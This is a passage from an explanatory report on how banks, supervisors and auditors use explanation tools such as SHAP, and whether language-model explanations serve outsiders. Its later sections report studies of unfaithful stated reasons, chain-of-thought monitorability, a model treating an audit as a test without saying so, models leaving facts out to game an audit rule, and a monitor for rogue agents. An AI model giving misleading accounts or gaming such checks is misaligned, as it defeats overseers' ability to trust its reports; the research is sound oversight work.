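A duty to justify decisions would therefore have to require, as the CJEU does, that the account describe what the organisation "actually applied", and someone would have to check that the description is accurate. The Consumer Credit Directive gives a refused applicant the right to a human review of the decision, but the reviewer works for the lender.

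## How do banks and their supervisors use explanations?

Bank supervisors are outsiders, but they can question a bank's managers and order changes, and they examined banks' models long before post-hoc explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME existed. If these tools help any outsider hold an organisation to account, they should help a bank supervisor. Finance is therefore the strongest test of the claim that the tools mostly serve insiders.

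Much of supervisors' interest in models comes from the fact that regulators let some large banks use their own to calculate how much capital they need. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, and a bad model can leave a bank with too little to survive a recession. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, notes that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning for this calculation.

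The paper also shows that supervisors have defined the problem in terms of what bank staff understand. In 2001, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, warned that a "black box" that bank staff did not understand well gave no confidence in the bank's estimates. In 2021, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, defined explainability as the extent to which bank staff reasonably understand an AI system's decisions. A bank could meet that definition without telling customers anything. The OECD's AI principles, by contrast, define explainability as enabling the people affected by an outcome to understand it.

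### From the developer to the supervisor

Suppose the lender in the earlier example is a bank that has replaced its points rule with a model built from hundreds of decision trees. As part of ordinary debugging while building the model, the developer runs SHAP, finds that the applicant's district strongly affects the model's output, and has to decide whether this is a fault.

The model then goes to a validator, who is usually another bank employee. Banks call the validator's job "effective challenge". According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the validator needs enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. A validator who sees the figure for district can ask the developer to retrain the model without that input. Outsiders usually can't run this test.

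Internal audit comes next. Auditors check whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff have followed its policies, but they generally don't repeat the validator's work. An auditor might therefore confirm, without looking at any SHAP charts, that somebody investigated the district figure.

| Who | What they do with an explanation | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Looks for faults and documents how the model works | Full, if the bank built the model |
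| Validator | Tests whether the design makes sense and challenges the developer | Usually the model and its data, but often less for a model the bank has bought |
| Internal auditor | Checks that the validation was rigorous and followed policy | Rarely needed for this task |
| Supervisor | Reviews the bank's account of its model and questions its staff | Can ask for it, but relies heavily on what the bank has documented |

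Before the supervisor sees an explanation, the bank has chosen the method, the settings and the cases. The supervisor may see only the final chart, produced after the developer dealt with the district problem. A log of the validator's objections and the developer's responses would probably be more useful. The Federal Reserve's guidance mentions using documentation to track recommendations, responses and exceptions.

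The validator can question the developer and stop a bad model, but both work for the bank and may suffer if a profitable model is delayed.

### American guidance before and after April 2026

For 15 years, the main American document on this process was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. It came out six years before SHAP and set no separate standard for explainability. It called for business staff to be able to question a model's assumptions when its output didn't seem to make sense. For models bought from vendors, it allowed that a bank might have to rely more on testing how the output changes with the input and on comparisons with other models.

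In 2021 the OCC filled part of this gap with a handbook that gave its examiners a direct reason to ask about explanations. Where a model's design was hard to evaluate, the bank had to determine whether the model was explainable enough for its use. Examiners were to assess whether the bank's risk ratings took explainability into account.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the handbook booklet. The new guidance refers to explanation only once, where the agencies list "interpretability measures" and comparison with other models as examples of ways to assess a model when examining its theory is impractical. The agencies still want banks to understand their models' limitations, but a bank can learn a lot about those from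 performance tests without knowing why the model refused anyone.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks with significant exposure to model risk, for example because they use many complex models. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls. They also plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including these systems.

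The guidance still covers a credit model built from decision trees. It might not cover the points rule in the earlier example, because it excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The rule would be more likely to count as a model if the bank had derived the 40 points for income from a statistical analysis of past loans than if a manager had picked the number.

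Another change concerns the validator's independence. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the guidelines they reviewed, including SR 11-7, required validators to be independent of the developers. The new guidance still calls for "sufficient independence" in effective challenge, but adds that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on how the bank organises its staff. That may suit a bank with few specialists, but it also makes it easier to justify using a validator who is organisationally close to the developers.

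The agencies state that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC's letter to banks, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), is slightly more careful and says that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. The agencies can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. SR 11-7 was also guidance and not law, so the change is smaller than it sounds, but an examiner who thinks a bank's SHAP analysis is inadequate now has to connect it to a more serious failing.

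### Stricter wording in Canada and insurance

Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), moved in the opposite direction. Its November 2023 draft of guideline E-23 expected a model to be explainable in terms of how it reached an outcome, and expected validation to ensure that the relevant stakeholders could understand the model. OSFI published the final guideline in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027.

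The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter than Japan's regulator about models bought from third parties. It bars firms from treating such a model as fit for purpose unless they fully understand it. Japan's regulator accepts validation based on the best information available. A bank using the same vendor's credit score in both countries could therefore comply in Japan but not in the UAE.

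Insurance supervisors have gone furthest in naming particular tools. In July 2025, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) published a paper on applying its existing principles to AI. According to a summary by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, supervisors should require insurers to explain outcomes meaningfully, especially those that materially affect customers or the insurer's solvency. The use of complex systems "could be conditional" on tools such as Shapley values or LIME. This is a suggestion to supervisors, and the IAIS warns about the tools' limitations.

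The suggestion has several alternatives. An insurer could use only simple models, or use complex ones just to challenge and adjust traditional models. If the risks are high or the explanation tools are too limited, it could consider a simpler model. If it can't make a very complex system explainable enough, it should consider other safeguards, such as better data management and human oversight. An insurer that couldn't get a reliable explanation from SHAP could therefore still keep its model by adding such safeguards.

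The IAIS also says that auditors and supervisors need more technical information than policyholders do. One of its examples for customers attributes 40% of a premium to driving history, 30% to the type of vehicle and 20% to location. Like the percentages Organisation A's staff could quote to loan applicants, these figures leave out what the customer is being compared with. They do not show whether driving history raised or lowered the premium, or by how much.

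### Why existing rules are hard to meet

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing in their own names rather than for the BIS, mostly accept the academic criticisms of post-hoc explanation tools. They warn that explanations can misdescribe the model, change drastically when the data changes slightly, fail to hold for a wider population, and mislead while seeming plausible. There is also no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct. They cite Rudin on inaccuracy and Bordt and colleagues on the lack of one true explanation, so academic criticism now informs advice to supervisors.

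A bank that uses a deep neural network may be unable to comply with a strict reading of a rule requiring it to explain how the model reached an outcome. The network's inputs interact in so many ways that nobody can conclusively attribute the output to particular combinations of them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a theory that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so a supervisor could have complete documentation of a model and still not understand it.

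Some existing rules also require a model's results to match intuition. Dutch regulators have pointed to one that requires the results of certain capital models to be "plausible and intuitive". But a machine learning model's unintuitive results can turn out to be better estimates. A bank that applied the rule by checking SHAP charts against expert opinion might discard a useful discovery, though it might also catch a shortcut like the cheek-raise detector's.

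Under rules that adjust scrutiny to risk, banks rate their models partly by complexity, and riskier models get more frequent and intensive checks. A model that nobody can explain is likely to get a high rating if the bank uses it for something important. The rules therefore require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call "somewhat ironic". Still, a bank arguably should face more questions about a model it doesn't understand.

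When a bank buys a model, the vendor may refuse to disclose how it works. The bank's validators then lose the advantages of being insiders, and its developers may know little more about the model than an outside auditor would.

### Accepting less explanation in exchange for safeguards

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues start from the fairly strict principle that, for critical decisions, supervisors could require models that are explainable by design, or at least "sufficiently informative" explanation techniques for models that aren't. Banks might need more than one technique. Given the results of Günther and colleagues, many of these explanations would be informative only if the bank also documented some limit on the model's complexity.

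How much explanation a bank should provide would depend on the use. Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* reproduces the paper's illustrative ratings:

| Use | Complexity of the model | Explainability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting emails with a decision tree | Low | Low |
| Customer support chatbots | Low to medium | Low to medium |
| Detecting fraud and money laundering | Medium to high | Medium to high |
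| Summarising or classifying documents | High | Low |
| Deciding on credit or insurance | High | High |
| Financial forecasting | Low | High |

Loan decisions are the hardest case on this list because both ratings are high. A summary that nobody can explain is usually tolerable, since an employee can compare it with the document. Nobody can check a loan refusal this way, because nobody will find out whether the applicant would have repaid.

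The more controversial proposal is a waiver for models that fall somewhat short of the explainability standard but perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. A bank would first have to justify the model's complexity, for instance by comparing the model with simpler ones in a range of scenarios. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that banning such models would stop banks and insurers from using technology that could improve risk management and serve customers better.

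This argument depends on complex models being better than simpler ones. Rudin would dispute that for tables of meaningful facts such as credit files, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that OSFI and the Global Risk Institute also doubted it in a report. The comparison Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose is a sensible way to find out, and in many cases it might show that the bank doesn't need the waiver.

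Performance is also a narrow test, because a model might predict defaults better by using a close substitute for an applicant's ethnicity or religion. The bank's performance figures would then support the waiver, and the applicant would lose the explanation that might have exposed the problem. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want supervisors to consider consumers' interests and how risky each use is, so a careful supervisor could refuse a waiver in this case. To do so, the supervisor would need evidence from tests other than accuracy.

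In return for the waiver, the bank would accept safeguards, including frequent tests of whether the model gives stable results, some of them run by third parties, and continuous monitoring of its output. Automatic "circuit breakers" could stop the model in extreme conditions, and the bank would have to be ready to withdraw it quickly if a flaw appeared.

For capital models, supervisors could limit the damage with an output floor, which stops a bank's model from reducing its capital requirement below a set percentage of the standard method's result. Suppose the standard method gives a requirement of £100 million and the bank's own model gives £60 million. The 72.5% floor in Basel III, the current international standard, would raise the requirement to £72.5 million, and a stricter 85% floor for unexplainable models would raise it to £85 million. The floor works even if neither the bank nor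 the supervisor understands the model. Refused applicants have no equivalent protection, because a floor limits the bank's risk but doesn't limit the harm from a wrong refusal.

Human oversight looks like a weaker safeguard. Philip Alexander's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, questioned how much banks should rely on it and suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more. An employee who must approve a score without knowing how the model produced it may have little basis for disagreeing.

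Banks may also be more eager for the waiver than ready to meet its conditions. In a survey of 300 banking executives in June and July 2026, 63% said they would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance, but only 18% said their banks had fully operational, embedded processes for governing AI models. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) notes that SAS and Microsoft sponsored the survey. Both companies sell AI products, so the 63% figure warrants caution.

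### How firms use the tools

The best regular evidence on how firms use explanations comes from Britain, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, jointly survey the industry. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the 2024 survey found that the most widely used explanation methods were feature importance (a ranking of inputs by their overall influence) and SHAP. Yet half the firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied the models.

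The regulators published the latest edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the main results from 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full survey:

| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems supplied by third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Third parties' share of the systems that firms consider highly material | 35% | 53% |

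The regulators warn that the sample and questions changed between editions, so part of the rise may not be real. But if more than half of the most important systems now come from outside suppliers, those systems are becoming harder to validate. Among respondents, 34% named limited transparency into external systems as a constraint on using them.

Nearly all the firms that completed the full survey (94%) had policies on AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. Monitoring and reviews are among the safeguards that would have to compensate for weak explanations. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems that firms reported. Many of these systems probably handle routine office work, so the figure is weak evidence about lending, but American supervisors have left generative AI out of their guidance entirely.

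FinRegLab, an American research organisation, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University to test whether explanation tools work for consumer lending. They assessed tools from seven companies and open-source methods such as SHAP and LIME on tasks that lenders must perform to comply with the law, including finding the reasons for a refusal and the sources of disparities between groups. They concluded in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022) that some tools could reliably identify important features of a model's behaviour, but that no tool was best at every task.

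This is more encouraging than the image experiments, in which heatmaps highlighted a watermark whether or not the model used it. Credit data comes in tables, and the researchers could check the tools' output by running the models. But a lender has to choose the right tool for its model and task, and a supervisor who sees only the result may not be able to tell whether the lender chose well.

### Can supervisors check for themselves?

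A 2025 survey by the Institute of International Finance and EY, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, found that explainability was the AI topic that firms and regulators discussed most. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, has held sessions with chief risk officers about applying its model risk principles. The agenda included explainability, data quality and monitoring, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). At separate meetings, banks and insurers told the PRA that they saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules.

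The clearest sign that an outside supervisor has examined explanations closely comes from Switzerland. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, reported in 2024 that it had looked more closely at explainability where firms had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. It went beyond checking that a validator had signed a form, and wanted to understand what drove an application's results and how the application behaved under different conditions. The finance professionals interviewed in 2025 couldn't have described this kind of review, since none of them worked for an outside supervisor. However, FINMA's account, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report it, doesn't establish that its staff used SHAP or LIME, and studying behaviour under different conditions may just mean running tests.

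Project Noor aims to give supervisors what the BIS calls "independent" tools, so that they can form their own opinions of a model instead of relying on the bank's. The BIS Innovation Hub in Hong Kong leads the project, with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA as partners. They plan a prototype that supervisors could use to verify a model's transparency, assess its fairness and test its robustness.

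If it works, Noor would resolve much of the objection about adversarial settings, because the supervisor would choose the method and the reference group. It would not fix the weaknesses of the methods. Supervisors would also need staff who can interpret the results and access to the models, which may be difficult to get when a vendor owns them. Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector on AI transparency project* reports that supervisors need enough technical literacy to challenge firms' models, even if nobody expects them to build advanced ones.

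One reason the BIS gives for Project Noor is that supervisors have no common, practical playbook for examining high-risk AI. The project's page, last updated in August 2025, lists Noor as ongoing and reports no results. Banks remain responsible for explaining their models regardless of the project.

### An outside check on an internal process

A bank supervisor fits Bovens's definition of a forum better than anyone else who might receive a SHAP chart, because it can demand answers and act on bad ones. To this extent, finance is an exception to the pattern Bhatt and colleagues found, since banks produce explanations knowing that an outsider may ask about them.

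Banks answer to their supervisors mainly for how well they control their models. The American agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", such as financial losses, errors in financial reports and poor management decisions. Under this definition, unfairly refusing a customer matters if it costs the bank money, perhaps through a lawsuit. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that existing guidelines on model risk don't explicitly cover what firms owe to the customers their models affect. The researchers recommend adding simple explanations for customers and channels for complaints and redress, partly because failures could damage the firm's reputation.

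Other rules protect applicants, including the duty to give reasons for a refusal, and regulators such as the FCA enforce consumer law. In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice to help firms apply its existing rules to AI, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Supervision can help applicants even when its main purpose is to keep the bank sound, because a supervisor that finds a discriminatory model while checking a bank's controls can act on it or pass the matter on.

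Banks use post-hoc explanations mainly as an internal control, before the supervisor arrives. Developers use them to find faults, and validators use them to decide what to challenge. The supervisor then checks whether that process was good enough. Applicants usually can't see that check either. American bank examination reports are confidential, so a refused applicant would normally never find out if an examiner had criticised the model behind the decision.

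## Do explanation methods for large language models serve outsiders any better?

A large language model answers a request, called a prompt, by generating text one word or part of a word at a time. Suppose the bank gives such a model an applicant's whole file, including letters and account statements, and asks whether to approve the loan. The model can also write reasons for its answer. A refused applicant could easily read these but would still need to know whether they were the real reasons.

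### Why feature attribution is hard to apply to text

SHAP suits tables because each column is a separate input. In a prompt, every word or part of a word is an input, and a loan file may contain thousands. Treating whole paragraphs as inputs helps, but exact Shapley values for 50 paragraphs would still require about 10¹⁵ subsets, compared with about a million for a 20-column table. Estimating the values from fewer subsets still requires running the model for each one. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the computation required limits the use of attribution on models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

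Deleting text also has effects beyond hiding a fact. In a table, SHAP can replace a missing value with values from other people, but a sentence with a missing word may be so odd that a language model refuses to answer. Even removing a comma can change the answer, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. The model may also rely on what it learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that models may still classify the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expressed it.

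Many tests of faithfulness also work by deleting words, so they have the same problems. According to the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, researchers rely on several indirect tests with different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

Attribution has two main substitutes. Researchers can read the reasons a model writes out, either in an explanation or in its chain of thought, which is the working many models produce before they answer. They can also use mechanistic interpretability, which studies the calculations inside the model.

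### How faithful are the reasons a model states?

Developers publish a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. In the 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) quotes this admission and proposes a test based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case.

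They gave 18 models questions based mostly on real records, such as whether a person with a certain job and education earned more than $50,000. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. The researchers then picked a similar record that differed in one or two facts, and had five language models predict the first model's answer to it, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

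$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *A* is the share of correct predictions, and NSG is normalised simulatability gain. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 78%, they gain 8 of the 30 available percentage points, so the NSG is 27%.

The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This is good evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about its own behaviour.

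However, between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. In the income task, by contrast, changes to sex, race or age did not make explanations more misleading than usual, but changes to education did.

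A regulator that has thousands of explanations and knows roughly how often they mislead could make some use of them, but an applicant has only one and can't tell whether it misleads. The scores also don't show how much a person would learn from the explanations, because the predictors were language models.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, got much worse results when they planted the real reason for a model's answer. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's chain of thought telling it to leave him out, for either a plausible reason or an extreme one, such as hatred of humans. Afterwards they asked the model why Einstein was missing.

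| Model | Lists that kept the usual item after an extreme reason | Lists that kept it after a plausible reason | Explanations that gave the planted extreme reason | Explanations that gave the planted plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The planted sentence usually changed the list, so the chain of thought did affect the answer. But the explanations mostly gave other reasons, such as a wish to cover more fields of science. The figures may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers report asking a follow-up question after every planted sentence, apparently even when Einstein was still on the list. In ordinary use, nobody inserts sentences into a model's chain of thought, either.

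Even so, the experiment suggests that an investigator should ask for the chain of thought rather than rely on an explanation written later. This favours insiders, because the companies behind closed models do not publish the full chain of thought. Hao and colleagues tested only open models for that reason.

Other evidence on the chain of thought is more encouraging. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) covers eleven models and finds that they tended to write out how they used a hint even when they could have used it without doing so. But this means later training could remove the habit. The newest models already show signs of change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought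 of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Can a reason made up afterwards still be evidence?

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, argue that auditors should keep and examine a model's stated reasons, or rationales, even if the model produced them after the decision. They start from Bovens's definition of accountability, in which a forum judges the account an actor gives, not the actor's hidden thoughts. They treat the AI system as a "proxy actor" whose rationale is the account, but stress that this is a method for audits and doesn't make the system responsible for anything.

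To show what rationales can reveal, researchers gave three small models extra training on advice that broke norms of fairness, then presented them with dilemmas about secrets and favouritism. Before this training, 40% of Llama's rationales cited safety rules and another 40% cited moral principles. Afterwards, 85% cited self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. Each percentage comes from about 20 responses, and the effect was weaker in Qwen, where about 70% of rationales still cited moral principles. The models' wording also resembled the training data, so an auditor with access to both the rationales and the data could link them.

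Herrewijnen and colleagues state the main objection: "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". If the bank's model gives a missed payment as the reason for a refusal when the real cause was the district, the applicant may spend months correcting the record and then be refused again. Herrewijnen and colleagues do see a role for stated reasons in audits and complaints, but only alongside safeguards such as a separate check on the explanation.

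The proposal is more convincing for patterns than for single cases. If a bank's model suddenly starts citing the bank's reputation to justify refusals, an auditor has good reason to ask what changed, whether or not any one rationale is true. But the bank can also change the pattern by instructing the model differently. When Nguyen and colleagues added a standing instruction to be honest and fair, every Llama rationale they checked cited moral principles, including those from the version trained to break norms. They also warn that a clear, consistent justification for a harmful act is harder to contest than a muddled one.

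An auditor needs the training data and standing instructions to compare rationales with other evidence, but the developer and the bank hold them. A rationale also can't justify the bank's decision to let the model judge loan files.

### Which reasons should an auditor check?

An auditor who can run the model can test a stated reason by changing a fact in the file and looking at the new answer. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) showed that concentrating these tests on the facts a model's explanation lists as important can reward the model for leaving facts out. Auditors may still choose to test this way, which seems sensible because each test costs money.

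In their setup, the model gives each fact a number from 0 to 1 for its influence on the answer. The true influence, Δ, is the probability that replacing the fact with another value changes the answer. The auditor estimates Δ from *n* replacements, and the penalty is the squared difference between this estimate and the reported number. An honest report still incurs an average penalty of

$$\frac{\Delta(1-\Delta)}{n}$$

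because an estimate from a few replacements is rarely exact.

Suppose replacing the applicant's district changes the bank's decision half the time, and the auditor tries three replacements. The decision can't change in exactly half of three tries, so an honest report of 0.5 still receives an average penalty of 0.25 / 3 ≈ 0.083. If the auditor tested the district, a false report of 0 would receive an average penalty of 0.25 + 0.083 ≈ 0.333. But an auditor who follows the reports never tests a fact with a reported influence of 0, so the false report receives no penalty.

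Testing facts at random, regardless of the report, removes the advantage of silence, because the false report brings four times the penalty of the honest one whenever the auditor tests the district. Not every test has to be random. Zhang and colleagues simulated a model that always chose the report with the lowest expected penalty. It reported 63% of facts truthfully when the tests depended on its reports, about 98% when the auditor reserved a tenth of the tests for random selection, and 100% when all tests were independent of its reports.

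A tenth is not always enough, however. If every fact has the same influence, their formula for the reserved share α at which honesty beats reporting nothing simplifies to

$$\alpha > \frac{1-\Delta}{1-\Delta+n\Delta}$$

With Δ = 0.5 and three replacements, the auditor must reserve more than 25% of the checks. With ten replacements, this falls to about 9%. The result also matters less for facts that always or never change the answer, because an honest report about them is exact and carries no penalty. Every fact in the hiring decision that Zhang and colleagues use to illustrate the problem is of this kind, so staying silent has no advantage over reporting honestly in their example.

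The researchers also tested five commercial models. When a table showed the expected reward for each report, the models nearly always picked the one with the highest expected reward, whether or not it was honest. They did so much less often without the table, so today's models seem unlikely to find the loophole by themselves. A bank might find it, because if it knew that an auditor checked only the facts listed in its explanations, it would have the same reason to leave a fact out.

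In one recorded example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered a question about a story in which Helen did badly on the maths questions in a job interview and John did well. Its answer was that John was good at maths. According to its explanation, gender had no influence, but changing the gender details changed the answer. An auditor who relied on the explanation would not have tested for this. The result doesn't prove bias, because if the test swapped Helen and John throughout the story, the correct answer would have changed too.

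This kind of check suits outsiders better than anything else in this area, because they only need to be able to run the system. Zhang and colleagues needed about 14,000 runs per model to test answers to 800 questions. An auditor would have to run the bank's own version of the system, including its standing instructions.

### Who looks inside the models?

When a language model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic's researchers use to put these into words. One model turns a list of activations into a short description, and a second model tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the list accurately. A description that leaves out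 too much will fail, but the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true.

Anthropic used this method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the activations indicated that Claude was treating a situation as a test, although Claude did not mention this in its written output. The researchers backed up these findings with other methods. They also released their code and trained versions for popular open models, so outsiders can study how the method works. But to repeat the audit, outsiders would need the activations of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic controls.

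The same is true of other recent tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a better way to read the concepts in a model's activations. They released their code and demonstrated the method on an open Qwen model. A regulator could use it to train staff, but results for Qwen aren't evidence about Claude.

Developers increasingly use these methods to find out why something went wrong, as engineers did with SHAP. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding models to immediate safety work, such as catching misbehaviour and tracing its causes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar change at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's team also helps explain incidents to the public, including one during cyber testing by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models.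 In that case, the developer's own staff were producing an account of why its model had misbehaved, even though an outside body ran the test.

Developers inform outsiders by publishing such findings in system cards and research posts, but they choose which analyses to run and report. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) gives outsiders another reason for caution, warning that many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

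### A bank that reads activations

Barclays has tried something similar outside the AI laboratories. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as looking up data or sending a message. Just before the agent acts, a tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks the model's activations into simpler features. Simple classifiers then use these features to predict whether the agent needs an outside tool and whether its next action is low, medium or high risk. The bank could let the action go ahead, block it or ask a person to review it.

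| Result | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on whether a tool was needed | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Correct on the level of risk | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Correct if the monitor had always answered "low risk" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| High-risk actions identified | 49 of 69 | 61 of 89 |

The monitor's risk ratings were right only slightly more often than always answering "low" would have been. It identified about 70% of high-risk actions but labelled most of the rest low-risk, and those errors are the ones that matter to a bank worried about an agent sending money or client data.

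Tatsat and Shater found that a simpler classifier, applied directly to the activations, was more accurate on data like the training data. They kept the autoencoder because its features can be labelled and inspected in an audit. Some labels, such as "password creation, security management", make sense as signs of risk, but an auditor would have to guess what others, such as "motivation / overcoming challenges", have to do with it. The researchers removed some features to confirm that the monitor relied on them, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show what caused the agent's own decision.

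*Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes the bank's monitor as a research setup, so it is not evidence that banks routinely monitor agents this way. Tatsat and Shater (2025) described mechanistic interpretability as not yet widely adopted in finance. The monitor is also an internal control, so its warnings would go to the bank's staff, who could use them to debug the agent or investigate a failure. Customers would benefit only indirectly.

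Barclays could build it because anyone can download GPT-OSS and Gemma and read their activations. A bank that sends loan files to a closed model over the internet can't read the model's activations and may not see its full chain of thought, so the bank is an outsider to the model even though it has full access to its own files and instructions.

The division between insiders and outsiders therefore persists. With closed models there may be two divisions, one between the developer and the bank and another between the bank and the applicant. The applicant gets a more readable explanation than before but is further from anyone who could check it. A bank supervisor could question the bank, although American guidance on model risk does not cover generative AI, and the bank might have to refer the hardest questions to the developer.

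## What do regulators and auditors need besides explanations?

A regulator or independent auditor who examines the lender's model usually wants to know whether the system treats some groups worse than others, whether it works as well as the company says, whether the lender followed its stated rule in a particular decision, and who is responsible if something went wrong. Post-hoc explanations can help an examiner decide where to look, but the answers have to come from other evidence.

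| Question | Evidence that can answer it | What a post-hoc explanation can add |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system treat groups differently? | Outcomes for each group, and pairs of cases that differ in one fact | Which inputs to investigate |
| Does it work as claimed? | Tests of a precise claim, and later results | A suspected shortcut to test for |
| Did this decision follow the stated rule? | A log of the inputs, model version and threshold, or a rule simple enough to apply by hand | A rough check on the stated reasons |
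| Who is responsible? | Records of who built, approved, configured and changed the system | Nothing |

### Counting outcomes and changing inputs

Suppose the lender's applicants belong to two ethnic groups. In group A, 75% have a high income, and in group B only 30% do. Half of each group has a clean repayment record, whatever their income. The lender approves anyone with a high income or a clean record, so it approves 87.5% of group A and 65% of group B. An examiner can find this gap by counting past decisions, without running the model.

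A controlled test gives a different result. If the examiner submits pairs of applications that are identical except for ethnicity, no decision changes, because the rule doesn't use ethnicity. Both results are correct, because the lender treats applicants who differ only in ethnicity the same way, but its income criterion excludes far more of group B.

SHAP would give ethnicity a figure of zero here, so an examiner who looked only at that figure would miss the problem. Once the count has revealed the gap, SHAP can help find its source. With group A as the reference group, the average SHAP figure for group B is 40 × (0.3 − 0.75) = −18 for income and zero for the repayment record, so income accounts for the whole difference between the groups' average scores. The examiner then knows to ask whether income predicts repayment well enough to justify 40 points. To answer that, the lender needs data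 on past borrowers.

To check whether a system works as claimed, an auditor needs a specific claim to test. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as comparing evidence with such a claim, within a stated scope and by stated criteria. If a company says its image classifier stays accurate when specified noise is added to the pictures, the auditor can add that noise and measure the accuracy. "Our credit model is fair and reliable" is too vague to test this way. An explanation may suggest a useful test, as when heatmaps raised the suspicion that the cheek-raise detector was relying on the mouth.

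Tomsett and colleagues pointed out that checking a single decision depends on stored records. For a credit model, the log should include the inputs, the model version, the threshold applied and whether an employee changed the result.

### How much access does an examiner need?

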